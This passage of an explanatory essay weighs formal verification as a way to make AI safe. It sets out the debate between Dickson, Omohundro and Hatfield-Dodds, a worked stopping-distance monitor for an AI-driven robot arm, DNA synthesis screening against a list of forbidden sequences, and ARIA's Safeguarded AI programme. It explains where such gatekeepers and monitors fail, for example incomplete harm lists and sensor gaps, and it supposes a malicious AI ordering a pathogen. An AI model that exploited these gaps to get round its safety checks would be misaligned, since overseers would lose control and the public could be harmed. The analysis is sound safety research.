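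Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows a proof about a particular program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A checker can also reject every program that comes without a proof. Rice's theorem allows this too, though the checker will reject some safe programs.

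CSER also points out that developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. For some properties, they don't even need to. Suppose that P can be any program at all, that it proposes speeds for a robot arm, and that its only connection to the motor is a small program with one rule:

> speed sent to the motor = P's proposal or 1 metre per second, whichever is lower

The motor never receives a higher speed, whatever P does. No general method can tell whether P will ever stop, but the proof doesn't depend on knowing that. The proof of the weekly payment limit works for any agent for the same reason.

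It works because the small program can compare two speeds. To enforce "never harm anyone", the program would have to recognise harm, which is usually difficult because of missing knowledge about the world, not undecidability. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

Andrew Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful for software, but in 2024 he disputed both papers' claims about what it can guarantee in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to look for faults in the landing software, but the tool did not guarantee that the spacecraft would land, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail.

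Dickson mainly objects that a proof needs a complete set of rules, which biology lacks. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms. Proving that a new virus is harmless, he argues, would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, over several years. Society is even harder to model. A genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, so a proof that a chatbot never misinforms anyone would have to cover readers whom its developers can't identify.

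Even with perfect rules, a prediction requires data about the present state of the world. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping an entire brain at the same level of detail would produce about a million times as much. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose to infer these facts from observations and allow for uncertainty, but the guarantee can then be no more reliable than the observations.

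Dickson also questions whether anyone could check such proofs. A computer can confirm that each step follows from the one before, but not that the DNA synthesiser on the laboratory bench matches the machine described in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. He concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme at the UK agency ARIA, lists a similar problem as unsolved: how to give people who receive a proof good reason to believe it is about the system they actually have.

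Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. Nobody has to verify every existing system, he argued, because engineers can design new ones so that proofs are possible. He also argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have formal models of their own fields, some of which researchers are now writing in Lean. (In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Ben Goertzel worries that a revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues would require the AI to stay within conditions where today's theories are known to be accurate.)

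Omohundro also expected AI to make proofs quick and easy to produce, and cited experts who predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Progress since then, including Claude's work in Dafny and Lean, supports him on this point. But easier proofs don't supply missing measurements. A biologist also can't use the laws of particle physics to predict what a new protein will do in the body, because nobody can carry out the calculation.

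In the discussion that followed, Omohundro described a narrower goal: protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. He wants software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak cryptographic keys, and social institutions that resist manipulation. The software and hardware goals are close to those of the seL4 and Nitro developers. Making institutions resist manipulation again raises Dickson's problem of modelling people.

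### Verified tools without a verified world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained the widely used Python testing library Hypothesis, makes a similar distinction in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and supports using AI to build formally verified tools and software, but he rejects the idea that this can replace other work on AI safety.

One of his objections is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Researchers could simplify the problem by treating the model's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the usual 64-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0 instead of 1. A proof about exact numbers may therefore be wrong about the running model. This objection doesn't apply to a security layer that leaves the model unverified.

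He also thinks that a world model only moves the problem, because its builders still have to convince people that it matches reality. He would rather they spent their time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues would answer that a formal model makes the same assumptions explicit. Explicit assumptions are useful if someone can test them.

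Some researchers hope to avoid the danger by building only verified tools instead of generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicitly written software can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks people would soon turn any capable AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. A layer that checks each action would still work on such an agent, but it would have to recognise which actions are harmful.

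### A robot arm near people

Suppose the company buys a robot arm to pack parcels, and an AI model chooses its movements. A monitor outside the model must bring the arm to rest before it can touch anyone. Let *v* be the arm's top speed, *b* the rate at which it brakes, *u* the fastest speed at which a person approaches, and *τ* the longest time between a measurement that shows a safe distance and the start of braking. The arm can travel *vτ* before it starts to brake and *v*²/2*b* while it brakes, and the person keeps moving all that time. The monitor therefore stops the arm whenever the distance between them is no more than

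> D = vτ + v²/(2b) + u(τ + v/b)

D is 0.68 metres for an arm that moves at 1 metre per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and reacts within 0.1 seconds, if the person walks at 1.6 metres per second. The proof covers every movement the AI might choose and every path the person might take at or below that walking speed. The person may still walk into the arm, but the arm will have stopped by then.

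Engineers can measure everything in this formula. They can test the brakes with the heaviest parcel and add a margin for errors in the distance sensor. If someone runs at 3 metres per second, the assumption about how fast people move is false, and the arm may still be moving at about 0.6 metres per second when they collide. The company can plan for this by increasing D to 1.1 metres, though the arm will then stop more often.

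Researchers are already using the simplicity of such limits. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), many robot safety rules depend only on the robot's position and its distance from nearby objects. The paper's system, FEARL, divides the robot's software in two. One part reduces the camera images and instructions to a short summary. The other part, which is safety-critical, chooses the action from this summary and the safety sensors. The division makes this second part small enough to verify, whereas verifying an undivided model is infeasible with current tools, according to the paper. For traditional planning and control, methods that offer guarantees have existed for years, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

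Such guarantees still depend on what the robot can perceive and on how its developers describe its actions. *GARV* (2026) presents a program that checks a robot's possible routes and returns either a certificate or a route that breaks the safety rule. The certificate holds only if the map and the description of each action are correct. If the arm's sensor fails to detect a child behind a box, the certificate does not ensure the child's safety.

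Distance also doesn't capture every harm. The arm could pack a knife with its blade exposed without coming near anyone. Cognizant's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) says that the usual approach works well for stable geometric limits, but that whether an action is legal may depend on earlier events or on permission. Cognizant's planner predicts the result of each action and removes actions it classifies as illegal. It broke fewer rules in simulation, but the paper reports difficulties when the robot's perception is wrong or when it has to turn a legal judgement into an exact physical limit. NVIDIA, which sells a safety platform for robots, also says that safety methods designed for structured spaces aren't enough for robots working outside cages. It supports its platform with engineering standards and outside assessments.

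### An order for DNA

Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof of safety before a laboratory synthesises a DNA sequence for a customer. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit. The AI would need a world model that relates molecular structure to disease. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving safety for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of our own genetic material does.

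Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something much easier, namely "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". Let A be the set of sequences the machine accepts, L a list of forbidden sequences and H the set of all harmful ones. A verified program can guarantee that the machine accepts nothing on the list:

> A ∩ L = ∅

This only requires comparing strings of letters. The public, however, wants the machine to accept nothing harmful:

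> A ∩ H = ∅

The list guarantees this only if it contains every harmful sequence, and nobody knows them all. Some may not exist yet, and a sequence that is useful for a vaccine may also be dangerous if someone misuses it.

Dickson's objections are much stronger against a proof about H than against one about L, where they have little force, at least if the laboratory can trust its machine. The supporters' claims are easiest to defend for L, but the hope of preventing a new pandemic depends on H. A laboratory could get closer to H by accepting only sequences with a long record of harmless use, but then it would have to refuse most new research.

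A probability limit doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to derive it from the same incomplete knowledge of biology. The limit would also have to be very low. If each of 100,000 orders independently carried a one-in-a-million risk of harm, the chance that at least one was harmful would be about 10%.

The arm and the DNA order need equally rigorous proofs. Engineers can test the assumptions about the arm with a stopwatch and a tape measure, but testing the assumptions about an unknown sequence would require biological knowledge that doesn't exist. A verified list would still stop a confused or malicious AI from ordering a known pathogen from that machine.

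### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is backing a programme of that name with £59 million. In early 2024, ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

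The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then its director, explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected. He now expected many of the necessary skills to appear in models without ARIA's help, so specialised research to teach those skills seemed much less valuable. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

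Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as technical advisor, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely. ARIA has moved £18 million from training models to open-source tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. It also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its initial focus. A funding call open until 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to test those components by attacking them. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

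ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the state of international politics, so it doesn't show that proofs about the physical world are impossible. Existing projects on physical systems will run to their planned end, and Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy grids and medical devices. For epidemiology, ecology and similar sciences, she suggests that researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent instead of correct, though a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about how the virus spreads.
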